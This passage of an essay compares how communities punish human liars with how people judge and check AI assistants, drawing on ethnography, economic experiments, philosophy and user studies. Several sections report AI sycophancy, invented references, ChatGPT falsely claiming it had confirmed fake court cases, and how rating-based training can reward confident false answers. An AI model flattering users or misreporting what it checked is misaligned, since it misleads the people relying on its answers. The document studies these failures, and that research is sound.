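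Boehm also thinks that group punishment shaped the human conscience over many generations, because people who could restrain themselves were less likely to be killed or shunned. If so, his figures suggest that punishment selected much more strongly against bullying than against lying. Killing ends a person's chance of having more children, whereas shaming and ostracism reduce it only a little, though Boehm notes that they happen much more often than killing.

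A survey of more societies did not include lying. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, searched one ethnographic text for each of 131 mostly non-industrial societies and recorded five offences: adultery, rape, cowardice in war, and breaches of religious and food rules. They found physical punishment in 38 per cent of the texts, fines or other material penalties in 35 per cent, execution in 34 per cent and damage to reputation in 25 per cent.

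The low figure for reputation probably reflects how ethnographers work, since a visitor is more likely to hear about an execution than about a whispered warning. The researchers found only one text stating that a particular punishment did not occur, so when a punishment is missing from the record, it is usually because the ethnographer didn't mention it. The survey is more useful for comparing types of society. Punishment through reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food. Material penalties were more common where people did store food, presumably because they had something to hand over. By analogy, a liar in a foraging camp would mainly risk his reputation, while one in a farming village might have to give up a pig, but nobody has tested this for lying.

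### Does everyone mean the same thing by a lie?

Communities also differ in which falsehoods they condemn. In the 1950s, the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil documented 120 rules among the Kapauku of New Guinea, including some about when lying was appropriate. The Mopan Maya of Belize define lying differently from most English speakers. In *On trying and lying* (2010), the anthropologist Eve Danziger reports that they judge a statement by whether it is false, and blame a speaker for a falsehood even if he believed it.

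By this standard, a man who sends a traveller to the wrong platform because he trusted an old timetable is at fault. If hearers make no allowance for honest mistakes, speakers have reason to check their facts and to keep quiet when they are unsure. But this could discourage people from passing on useful but uncertain warnings, such as a rumour of a landslide.

The Mopan may be an extreme case of a wider pattern. *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which people in ten societies judged stories about theft, poisoning, physical harm and forbidden food. People in every society thought punishment more appropriate for intentional offences, but intention mattered much more in some societies than in others. The stories did not include lies, so the study doesn't show whether other societies treat false statements as the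 Mopan do.

This evidence is thin, and it is more about how people judge falsehood than what they do to liars. Those judgements could still matter a lot, because the experiments on lying described below took place in societies where people generally distinguish a lie from a mistake, and their results may not hold where people care less about that distinction.

### Do people punish the lie or the loss?

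A buyer who overpays for a lame animal because the trader lied has two reasons to be angry, the lost money and the lie. To separate their effects, researchers have to compare people who suffered the same loss with and without being lied to.

In *Truth or Consequences* (2003), Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness tested whether people punish lies even when it costs them money. One player told another how he intended to play a game, but didn't have to keep his word. After the game, the second player could give up some money to reduce the first player's earnings. People were more willing to punish an unfair move when it followed a deceptive message than when the first player had announced it honestly.

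Victims may simply want revenge, but bystanders object to lies too. In *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment*, Yohsuke Ohtsubo and colleagues (2010) found that people who had watched a game without losing anything in it would also pay to punish a dishonest player. Most of a liar's potential critics are people he hasn't cheated, like the villagers who only heard about the lame animal.

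Lying also seems to do more lasting damage to trust than selfishness alone. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had participants play a game in which they repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a partner. The partner first kept the money and later began to return a fair share. A run of fair behaviour could restore trust if he had only been selfish. But when he had been just as selfish and had also deceived the participant, trust never fully recovered, even if he apologized, promised to change and then behaved well. A promise normally sped up the recovery, but it helped less if the partner had lied.

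How long people hold a grudge can determine whether someone gains by lying. In the earlier example, the trader gains 10 from his lie and his expected loss is 12. If the villagers forgive him in half the time, he loses 1 with each of them instead of 2. His expected loss falls to 6, so he does better by lying.

The participants in Schweitzer's experiment were strangers who played a few rounds and didn't expect to meet again, so they had no reason to make peace with someone who had deceived them. The Ju/'hoansi who took back the exiled hunter had known him for years and could expect to hunt with him again. People who depend on one another may forgive sooner than the experiment suggests, or they may keep cooperating but stay wary.

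### Warning others or paying to punish

The villagers might achieve more by warning others about the trader than by fining him. *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016) compared these two responses in an online experiment with 265 Americans. The offence was selfishness, and each group could see what its members had done, so nobody could lie about it without being caught.

Participants played four rounds in groups of four, with new partners each time. In every round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and split equally among the four players. Each point contributed produced two points for the group but returned only half a point to the player who gave it. If three players gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the fund grew from 30 to 60 points and each player received 15. The free-rider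 also kept his original 10 points, so he ended with 25.

Some participants could then give up one point to take three from another player. If each of the three contributors gives up two points to punish the free-rider, he loses 18 and ends with 7, while they end with 13 each. He no longer gains by being selfish, but the group's total has fallen from 70 to 46. Other participants could send a note about a player to his next group without giving up any points. One wrote, "This person only donated half their amount. Probably kind of a jerk". A third set could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

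| Average per player | Gossip impossible | Gossip possible | Punishment impossible | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points contributed in each round | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Total earnings over four rounds | 55.9 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 55.2 |

Gossip increased contributions and earnings, although the effect on contributions was just short of statistical significance. Punishment had no reliable overall effect on contributions, and it clearly reduced earnings. Players who could both gossip and punish earned about 13 points more than those who could only punish.

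The benefits of gossip also lasted after participants could no longer gossip. In a second game, one player could send up to 10 points to another, who received three times the number sent and decided how many to return. Participants who had been able to gossip earlier sent 7.9 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the others, and returned 40 per cent of what they received, compared with 32 per cent. Whether participants had been able to punish earlier made no difference.

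This comparison favours gossip in some ways. Wu and colleagues let players gossip for free, whereas a gossiper in a village may anger the person she talks about. Players also had no obvious reason to write false notes. Four rounds may be too few to show the benefits of punishment, since it seemed to raise contributions towards the end. The researchers also had to stand in for some participants who failed to log in or dropped out.

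In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (2014), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Michael Schultz ran an experiment in which groups could exclude players. Players readily shared information about one another and used it to exclude selfish members. The rest could then contribute with less fear of being exploited. Players who had been excluded went on to contribute about as much as everyone else.

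Excluding the trader would protect his future customers even if it didn't change him. It might also make him more honest, just as exclusion made selfish players more generous. But those players knew that their next group would see what they contributed. A trader who can hide an animal's faults might instead learn to lie more convincingly.

### Do people outside laboratories pay to punish?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that people often pay to punish others in experiments but seldom do so in small communities. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) suggests that the design of the experiments may explain the difference. Participants who dislike what another player did can often only pay to punish him or do nothing. In ordinary life, they could also refuse to help him, avoid him, join others in expelling him or make sure the victim was compensated.

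Raihani and Bshary also doubt that punishment does much to reform people. In experiments with pairs of players, a selfish player's decision to cooperate depended heavily on whether his partner had cooperated in the previous round. Once researchers accounted for this, punishment had no additional effect, and in some studies it made people less cooperative. Raihani and Bshary suggest that punishers often want to bring the other person down to their own level or below it, whether or not he behaves better afterwards. A rival trader who leads the attack on a liar may have this motive.

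Western students aren't the only people who will give up money to punish unfairness in a game. Molho and colleagues describe experiments by Joseph Henrich and his colleagues in 15 varied populations, and at least some people in every population did so. But outsiders had brought the game, so this doesn't establish what people do in their own disputes.

The survey of 131 societies seems to contradict Guala more directly, since it found execution, fines and physical punishment each in about a third of the texts. So does Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues' *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, which draws on nearly 4,000 passages about 60 societies. The researchers estimate that people other than the victim punished offenders in about 94 per cent of the societies, and that victims themselves did so in about 67 per cent. A society counted if at least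 two passages contained confirmed evidence of the practice, so the figures show how widespread punishment is but not how often a given offender is punished.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of punishment. Raihani and Bshary count an action as punishment only if it leaves the punisher worse off, at least for a while. Both surveys count anything that leaves the offender worse off, including ridicule and gossip. A village where everyone laughs at a liar has plenty of punishment under the second definition and very little under the first.

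The Ju/'hoansi show how people can punish others with little harm to themselves. Wiessner found bad consequences for the critics in only 11 of 124 cases of group criticism, mostly tension or a temporary end to sharing. People often began with jokes, and men let women criticize other men because an argument between two men was more likely to turn violent. Some of those present usually held back, and nobody punished them for it, so the offender had enough friends left to stay in the camp. However, only 18 of the 124 cases led to visible reform or a stated intention to reform.

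People also seem to accept criticism more readily from a group. Molho and colleagues cite a study in eight countries where people in every country thought it more appropriate for a group to punish an offender than for one person to do it. A single accuser may seem to be pursuing a private quarrel. The Ju/'hoansi called people who criticized often and harshly "biting things", though they were sometimes relieved when somebody raised an awkward matter.

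Elsewhere, penalties mainly settle matters between the offender and the victim. Garfield and colleagues summarize a study by Singh and Garfield of 444 offences among the Mentawai, who grow crops and keep animals on islands off Sumatra. Offenders usually pay the victim in pigs, trees or cooking pans. The rule of thumb for theft is twice the value of what was taken, and offenders pay more if they tried to conceal the offence. People who spread malicious rumours can also have to pay.

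In the 302 cases with reliable details, Singh and Garfield found no outsider who demanded a payment on the victim's behalf or punished someone for refusing to pay. Outsiders often mediated instead. Payments were less likely when both parties belonged to the same clan, whose members have other reasons to keep cooperating. These results fit the idea that payments repair a damaged relationship, but give little support to the idea that the whole community enforces its rules. However, the results come from one society, and victims could not have reported offences they never discovered.

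In one Mentawai dispute over a suspected lie, a man paid his great-uncle to find him a pig, then suspected that the old man had stolen a pig from him and sold it back. He accused him publicly, and the great-uncle came to his house. The man asked only for a replacement, without the usual penalty. The great-uncle offered to swear his innocence by cutting rattan, in a ritual that the Mentawai believe kills liars. But he added that if he survived it, his accuser should keep away from him, and that if his accuser survived, he would keep away in turn. The accuser then dropped the matter. He said that they were the only two members of their clan in the community and relied on each other for help.

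The ritual let the great-uncle risk something on his word, but his great-nephew backed down before anyone could test it. The great-nephew stood to lose more by breaking with his only clansman than from the theft of a pig. The villagers can more easily stop dealing with a travelling trader, as long as someone else will sell them animals.

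## What does an AI speaker give these checks to work on?

The villagers can stop dealing with the trader because they know who he is and what he said about the animal. Suppose the buyer had also described the animal's stiff walk to an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and it had told her the stiffness would pass in a few days. She would then have two speakers to blame, but it is hard to say what blaming the assistant would involve.

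Such an assistant runs on a language model, a program that predicts the likely next words in a text. The company that makes the model, called the developer, trains it on a huge collection of writing and then adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers. A model, or an assistant that runs on one, is an AI speaker when it tells a person something. The table compares an AI speaker with the trader on the points that matter to source vigilance.

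| What a hearer looks for | The trader | An AI speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of competence | He talks knowledgeably about animals | It writes like an expert on almost any subject |
| Motive | He profits from the sale | It has no share in the sale, but its training favours answers people like |
| Track record | Neighbours remember his earlier sales | Each user sees only her own conversations |
| Lasting identity | He is the same man next week | The developer can change the model and keep the name |
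| A chain back to a witness | He can say who bred the animal | It draws on more texts than it can name |
| Something to lose | Customers and standing | Probably nothing, though its developer has customers |

### What fluency and warmth show

A trader who talks easily about hooves and tendons has probably spent years around animals. Magnus similarly argues in *On trusting chatbots* that people who learn to write like physicists usually learn some physics along the way, so the style is some evidence of knowledge. But a language model learns the style from examples, and it can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one.

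*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) broadens this argument, calling the fluency, warmth and apparent disinterest of AI speakers "honest non-signals". These traits are honest because the assistant really is fluent and has no stake in the sale, but they aren't evidence of what they would indicate in a person. A neighbour who spends an evening worrying about your animal gives up her time, which is some evidence of her goodwill. The assistant gives up nothing and would be just as attentive to anyone at any hour, so its attention isn't evidence of goodwill.

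People discount some signals that take little effort to produce, such as advertising slogans, because they know that anyone can print a slogan and they can see what the advertiser wants. Maynard argues that AI answers lack both of these warning signs. They look as though they took effort, they address the user's own situation, and nobody seems to be earning a commission. A vigilant user who looks for reasons to doubt a claim may therefore find none and accept it.

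The lack of a motive is less reassuring than it seems. Maynard cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained on people's ratings tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Hearers normally catch a flatterer by asking what he wants, but that doesn't work when the flattery comes from training.

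Maynard himself calls all this a hypothesis. He cites a large study in which AI-written messages changed people's attitudes more than human-written ones, but the AI messages may simply have contained better arguments. A direct test would compare equally fluent answers from people and from AI speakers, some true and some false, and measure whether fluency increases belief more for the AI answers. Researchers could also add hedges and hesitations to AI answers and see whether people believe them less.

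Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when users have been warned, face a serious decision, know the subject, compare several sources or have often seen the system make mistakes. Researchers would have to specify these conditions in advance; otherwise they could use them to explain away almost any cautious user. He also allows that people may learn new habits, as they learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century.

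### Judging a speaker who isn't there

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, agrees that the surface misleads people but explains it differently. When people can't judge a claim, they normally judge the speaker instead. Kubsch argues that an AI speaker gives them no real person to judge, so they imagine one from the tone of the answer and their own idea of an expert, and judge that person.

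Two people can therefore read the same answer and imagine different speakers. Someone who thinks of science as certain and technical may imagine an authority she has no right to question, and so accept the claim without examining it. Someone whose community scientists have harmed may imagine a person to be wary of and reject the claim, also without examining it.

Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) had already compared talking with a chatbot to make-believe. Children who pretend to drive a fire engine know that it is a cardboard box, but Kubsch's readers mistake their judgement of an imaginary person for knowledge about the source.

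The two accounts lead to different predictions. If readers become less vigilant, as Maynard suggests, a smooth and confident answer should make most of them more trusting. If Kubsch is right, the same answer should make some readers more trusting and others more suspicious, and researchers should be able to predict which readers will react which way from what they said about science beforehand.

Kubsch proposes another test, in which readers see claims that seem odd to them but that they don't know enough to judge. He expects readers with well-adjusted vigilance to check other sources or suspend judgement, and the rest to accept or reject the claim based on who they imagine is speaking. He acknowledges that nobody has yet measured vigilance in this sense, especially when the AI speaker is confidently wrong.

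### Going back to a witness

A hearer who can't judge a speaker can sometimes turn to the person who told the speaker. In plain chat, an AI speaker doesn't name anyone who told it, or even mark its answer as hearsay, as the Tariana ending for "told" does.

References restore part of the chain if they are real. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals in which a leading model, working without access to the scientific literature, had fabricated 44.5 per cent of the references. Magnus reports that a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, though it had no access to any.

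A reference from an AI speaker is therefore another claim to check. It can be worth checking, though, because it may lead to a vet who examined lame animals and signed her findings. The reader can then apply the ordinary human checks to the vet.

### Whose track record is it?

A user wouldn't need these checks if she knew how often the assistant was right. One way to find out is to ask it about things she already knows, which Magnus calls calibration. This works with most human sources because it would be a coincidence if they were reliable only on the things she already knew.

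Magnus tested ChatGPT in 2023 by asking about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. The chatbot explained a related, much-discussed argument well. But in one exchange it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the label itself names James, Rudner and Douglas. Newer models may well get this right, but users still have to find out where those models' knowledge ends.

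A track record also has to belong to something that stays the same. Magnus points out that developers adjust and retrain their chatbots without changing the name. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved generally, or the developer may have fixed only that answer. Companies also put language models into search engines, word processors and many other products. The same model might answer as a shop's help desk and as a homework tutor, and someone it misled in the shop would have no reason to be wary of the tutor.

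An assistant that is wrong once in 100 answers has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 299 questions without a mistake. So a user who wants to be 95 per cent sure that an assistant is wrong less often than that needs 299 correct answers in a row, all to the same kind of question. If she checks one answer a day, this takes about ten months, and she has to start again if the developer replaces the model in the meantime.

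People might attach the record, and the reputation that grows from it, to several different things:

| Possible holder of the reputation | Does its past predict its next answer? | Can it lose anything? |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a model | Fairly well, on similar questions | Probably not |
| A product name | Less well, because the model behind it changes | No, but its owner can |
| The developer | Only roughly, because it may run many models | Customers, money and standing |
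| A business that uses the model in its own service | Only until it changes the model | Customers, money and standing |
| "AI" in general | Hardly at all | No |

In the village, a trader's past sales help predict his next one, and he loses customers if he is caught cheating. With AI speakers, the most informative record belongs to the model version, which probably has nothing to lose. The developer does have a lot to lose, but its record combines many systems and uses, so it is a weaker guide to any one of them.

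The developer's reputation still gives people some reason to trust an AI's answers. People believe a respected newspaper's report of the lottery numbers without knowing who typed them, because the paper takes care to get them right. A developer also has reason to reduce errors that its customers notice. But its reputation depends on an enormous number of answers, and one bad answer about a stiff-legged animal will hardly change it.

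Some philosophers go further and treat the chatbot as speaking on behalf of the people or company behind it. Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that in most conversations with a chatbot nobody has the father's role, because no person chose the sentence or knew it was coming. The comparison works better when an organization has agreed in advance to stand by whatever its system produces, as when a police department uses a system to issue traffic fines. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also denies that this approach settles who is responsible, and concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility.

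### Could an AI speaker deserve trust?

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object. A tax adviser who cheats you betrays you, but a car that won't start only disappoints you. To deserve trust as a person, an informant must at least believe what he tells you. Pritchard borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed on learning that she didn't believe them. A language model is more like a thermometer than a liar in this respect because, according to Pritchard, it doesn't understand what it produces and so can't believe or disbelieve it.

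That leaves the trust people place in objects. Pritchard argues that a trustworthy object must be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail, and that a high success rate is not enough. A parachute might open 99 times in 100 yet nearly jam every time, and nobody who knew this would want to jump with it. He thinks AI speakers are similar because they are usually right but also make things up, which he takes as a sign that they are indifferent to truth. On his view, a person doesn't gain knowledge by trusting one, even when its answer is true, but she can gain knowledge with its help if she has independent support for what it tells her.

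Part of his evidence is that a chatbot usually withdraws an invented claim as soon as someone challenges it, whereas a deceiver would stick to the story. But models trained on ratings also back down when users are wrong, so a quick withdrawal may show only that the model is agreeable.

Also, probably not every answer is close to failing. An assistant might name the right capital of France however the question is phrased, yet change its answer about an obscure thesis when a single word is altered. Researchers could ask the same questions in many ways and count how often a correct answer turns into a wrong one. If this rarely happened on some subjects, Pritchard's argument would be weaker there, though users would still need to know which subjects those were.

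The premise that models have no beliefs is also open to dispute. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today, and who is on the way to making assertions but not quite making them. They don't conclude that chatbots have full beliefs.

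In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) assumes that current systems have no mental states, but recommends treating them as if they were human speakers when the comparison helps answer a question. This is a sensible way to study them, as long as nobody infers from it that they share other traits of human speakers.

If a model did have something like beliefs, a false answer that contradicted them would come close to a lie. If it has none, its false answers are neither lies nor honest mistakes. Magnus and others call them bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for whether it is true. People resent liars and forgive honest mistakes, but neither response obviously suits such a speaker.

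In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reach the related conclusion that the word "honest" applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. This follows from their definition of an honest act as one that gives another person reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in what the two of them are doing. Trust, in their view, is more than reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to set their clocks, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. "Honest" could apply to Claude if its developer, Anthropic, is right to describe it in terms that apply to persons, but not to the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes to build without agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether an AI system could be a person.

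They also point out that honesty depends on a speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is doing her job, but a friend who kept quiet about the same facts might be dishonest. People use AI speakers as friends, doctors, therapists and legal advisers, sometimes in a single conversation, and nobody has settled which role the system has. Even a user who accepts that Claude can be honest may not know what honesty requires of it in a particular conversation.

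### Believing an answer without trusting a speaker

People rely on thermometers even though thermometers have no standing in any community. The philosopher Ernest Sosa attributes this trust to an instrument's repeated success, and people might come to believe an AI speaker for the same reason. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks the comparison is incomplete because theories of instruments cover readings, such as the level on a fuel gauge, and offer little about claims in ordinary language. He also rejects the comparison with human testimony, which assumes a human speaker, and proposes a separate category of "technology-based beliefs".

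A more practical difference is that questions to a chatbot don't lie on a scale as temperatures do. A thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will almost certainly be right at 25, but a chatbot's success with two questions is little evidence that it will answer a third correctly. Test results can justify relying on a particular version of a model for a narrow and well-tested task, such as adding up invoices. They give much less reason to rely on a general assistant that people ask about everything from tax to lame animals.

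Content vigilance doesn't need a speaker, and Kubsch thinks people should rely on it most. He imagines a student who asks an AI speaker why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved can reject this at once. But the AI might instead cite the work-energy theorem and say that the ball loses energy because gravity works against it on the way up. This is also wrong, because the ball regains all of that energy on the way down. It actually loses energy as heat and sound when it deforms against the floor. The student knows enough to work this out, but she may not try because the answer sounds technical.

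This check is least useful when people know little about a subject, which is when they most need advice. The buyer asked about the stiff walk because she knew little about animals' legs, so the answer "it will pass in a few days" didn't contradict anything she believed.

### What happens to the deterrence condition?

A human speaker loses more than he gains by lying when d × n × c > b. The chance of exposure, d, depends partly on the animal, which will keep limping whether a person or an AI said it wouldn't. An AI speaker is easier to expose in one respect, because the buyer may still have its exact words on her screen.

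She can also tell the village, so n need not be small. But the news is less useful to her neighbours, because the assistant may answer the same question differently for them, and by next month a different model may be running under the same name.

The harder question is whether anyone bears c, the loss. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for asserting something. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to impose a loss on it as a sanction. The sanction only has to be possible, so a liar whom nobody catches has still made an assertion.

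Williams and Bayne explain that a speaker is open to sanction, in this sense, when hearers keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and ratings during training may make it sensitive to their opinion. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could harm. Their example is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. Enough presses make the thermometer clean and recalibrate itself, but they don't punish it.

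Similarly, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Bullshit chatbot apologies* that a chatbot's apology has the wording of an apology, but no one takes responsibility. The developer can bear a loss, but usually a very small one for any single answer.

The model doesn't seem to receive the gain, b, either. The trader earns 10 from his lie, but the assistant earns nothing from its false reassurance. If c and b are both zero, the condition fails, but there is also no profit motive to counter. The developer does gain if the buyer likes the answer and comes back.

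The self-cleaning thermometer suggests why a system with nothing to lose might still become more accurate. It changes in response to complaints whether or not they hurt it, and ratings change a language model in a similar way. Something like the deterrence condition then applies during training. Suppose a confident false answer scores 2 points more than "I don't know" when the rater misses the mistake, and 8 points less when he catches it. If raters catch 10 per cent of such mistakes, the false answer gains on average

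0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 point

and training favours it. The false answer does worse only if raters catch more than 20 per cent, and a rater who has never seen the animal walk has little chance of catching this one.

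## Do people watch AI speakers as closely as human ones?

The buyer could have asked the assistant how it knew that the stiffness would pass, or objected that the animal had already been stiff for a month. Some users do answer back like this. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from chats that users had shared publicly and ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make available. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7 per cent of these replies, the user either checked the answer, for instance by asking for a source, or said it was wrong. In the rest, the user carried on without showing doubt.

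The answers often sounded better sourced than they were. Of the same 368,644 answers, 31.9 per cent appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33 per cent gave an explicit web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because a small audit suggested that only about two-thirds of the apparent appeals to authority were genuine, and the released records may leave out links that users saw.

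Users checked answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most scrutiny, they checked or challenged more than 70 per cent of the answers. Conversations like these were more common when the user began with a technical problem (14.0 per cent) than with a writing task (5.2 per cent). This may be because users can see straight away that the advice was bad if their program still won't run. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that the user would check it instead of accepting it rose by only about 10 per cent.

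Logs like these miss much of what users do. A user who looked the answer up elsewhere and then carried on counts as having accepted it, and one who gave up and closed the window doesn't appear at all. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether 28.7 per cent is too much scrutiny or too little. They used a language model to classify the replies. One person reviewed samples of those it had marked as checks or challenges and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody estimated how many it had missed. There are also no matching records of conversations with humans, so we don't know how often the same people would have questioned a vet or a neighbour.

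### AI and human advisers compared

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI advisers with human ones. They entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked them to decide how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully whether their adviser was ChatGPT or a person. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

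Participants rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy than human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of a human adviser about 74 per cent of the time. Participants also rated the AI as more sycophantic, by 0.63 standard deviations, and it did affirm what the person planned to do more often, in 87 per cent of conversations compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

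The more an adviser agreed with participants, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was. The correlation was about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. People trying to judge whether an adviser means well may therefore take flattery as a good sign, whether it comes from an AI or a human.

The trust made no detectable difference to how much people gave. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But they had little opportunity to follow one kind of adviser more than the other, because both suggested about £36 on average when they named a sum. There was also no right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have believed the AI if it had said something false.

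The AI also wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers only about 65, so participants may simply have preferred the adviser who wrote more. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, avoided this problem by changing only the style of the advice and keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Their 285 American participants rated advice written like a financial planner's above advice written like an AI's on nine of ten measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations (0.24 for trust). Most of these preferences remained when the advice had no label. So people don't seem to favour AI advice in general, and the amount the AI wrote probably contributed a lot to its high ratings in the donation experiment.

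People may also turn to AI because they distrust one another. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35 per cent of the time and an AI 28 per cent. They mostly preferred the AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted other people less chose the AI more often, but with so small a sample, this is only weak evidence.

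Yuan, Allott and Kissine are running a more direct test, described in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*. They plan to show 180 people general-knowledge statements with conflicting verdicts from an AI and a human. They will tell some participants that the AI is more accurate, others that the human is, and others nothing. If people care only about accuracy, an AI and a human that are equally accurate should sway them equally. The researchers have finished the preliminary experiment but have no results yet from the main one.

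### What happens after a mistake

People lose confidence in a witness who turns out to be wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same happens with an AI. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

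On the first four questions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. The first two rows come from experiments with 123 and 128 students, and the last two from a third experiment with 203 students, in which the AI's fifth answer was always wrong.

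| Participant's own view on the fifth question | Learned the correct answers along the way? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who never learned the correct answers trusted an always-wrong AI about as much as an always-right one; the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance. Those who learned the answers adjusted their trust in the right direction. Similarly, people mostly catch human liars through later evidence and seldom by noticing something as the lie is told. But people often ask an AI about things they can't check, so they may never get that evidence.

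Some participants adjusted too little. Suppose a user starts out 80 per cent confident that an assistant is right nine times in ten, and otherwise thinks it is no better than tossing a coin. After four errors in a row, her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1⁴) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1⁴ + 0.2 × 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.006

or less than 1 per cent. Yet 61 per cent of the unsure participants still adopted the fifth answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of unsure participants would have switched by chance. The rest may have found the AI's argument convincing in itself, which would be reasonable if they could judge it, but on these questions they knew little.

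Participants realized that the AI had often been wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it meant well. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely as explanations, although the researchers had instructed the AI to mislead them.

In a fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The adviser was right on either all four early questions or two of them, and all 263 people receiving advice found out the correct answers as they went along.

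| Share who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had been right four times | 90% | 51% |
| Adviser had been right twice | 55% | 45% |
| Adviser was now arguing for the right answer | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser was now arguing for the wrong answer | 63% | 33% |

Errors reduced the AI's influence by 35 points and the human advisers' by only 6, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. So people do hold mistakes against an AI, and in this experiment they did so more than against a person. But the AI started with more influence. On the first question, 83 per cent of people gave way when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 50 per cent when a human did. After two errors in four, the AI had roughly as much influence as the human advisers had at the start.

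Participants didn't know whether their adviser was an AI. Nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly, but those with a human did no better than chance. The experiment therefore compares how well AI and human advisers argued more than it compares people's attitudes to the two. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers had no special knowledge of the subject.

Human advisers were least persuasive when defending wrong answers they didn't believe. They persuaded 43 per cent of people of a wrong answer they had chosen themselves, but only 26 per cent of one they had earlier rejected. With right answers, they persuaded more people when they had earlier rejected the answer (74 per cent) than when they had chosen it (56 per cent). If lying takes mental effort, as Michaelian thinks, we would expect advisers to struggle with any answer they didn't believe, so these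 results only partly fit that view. The AI persuaded 63 per cent of people of wrong answers, more than the human advisers did even when they believed the answers.

### Do children prefer accurate machines?

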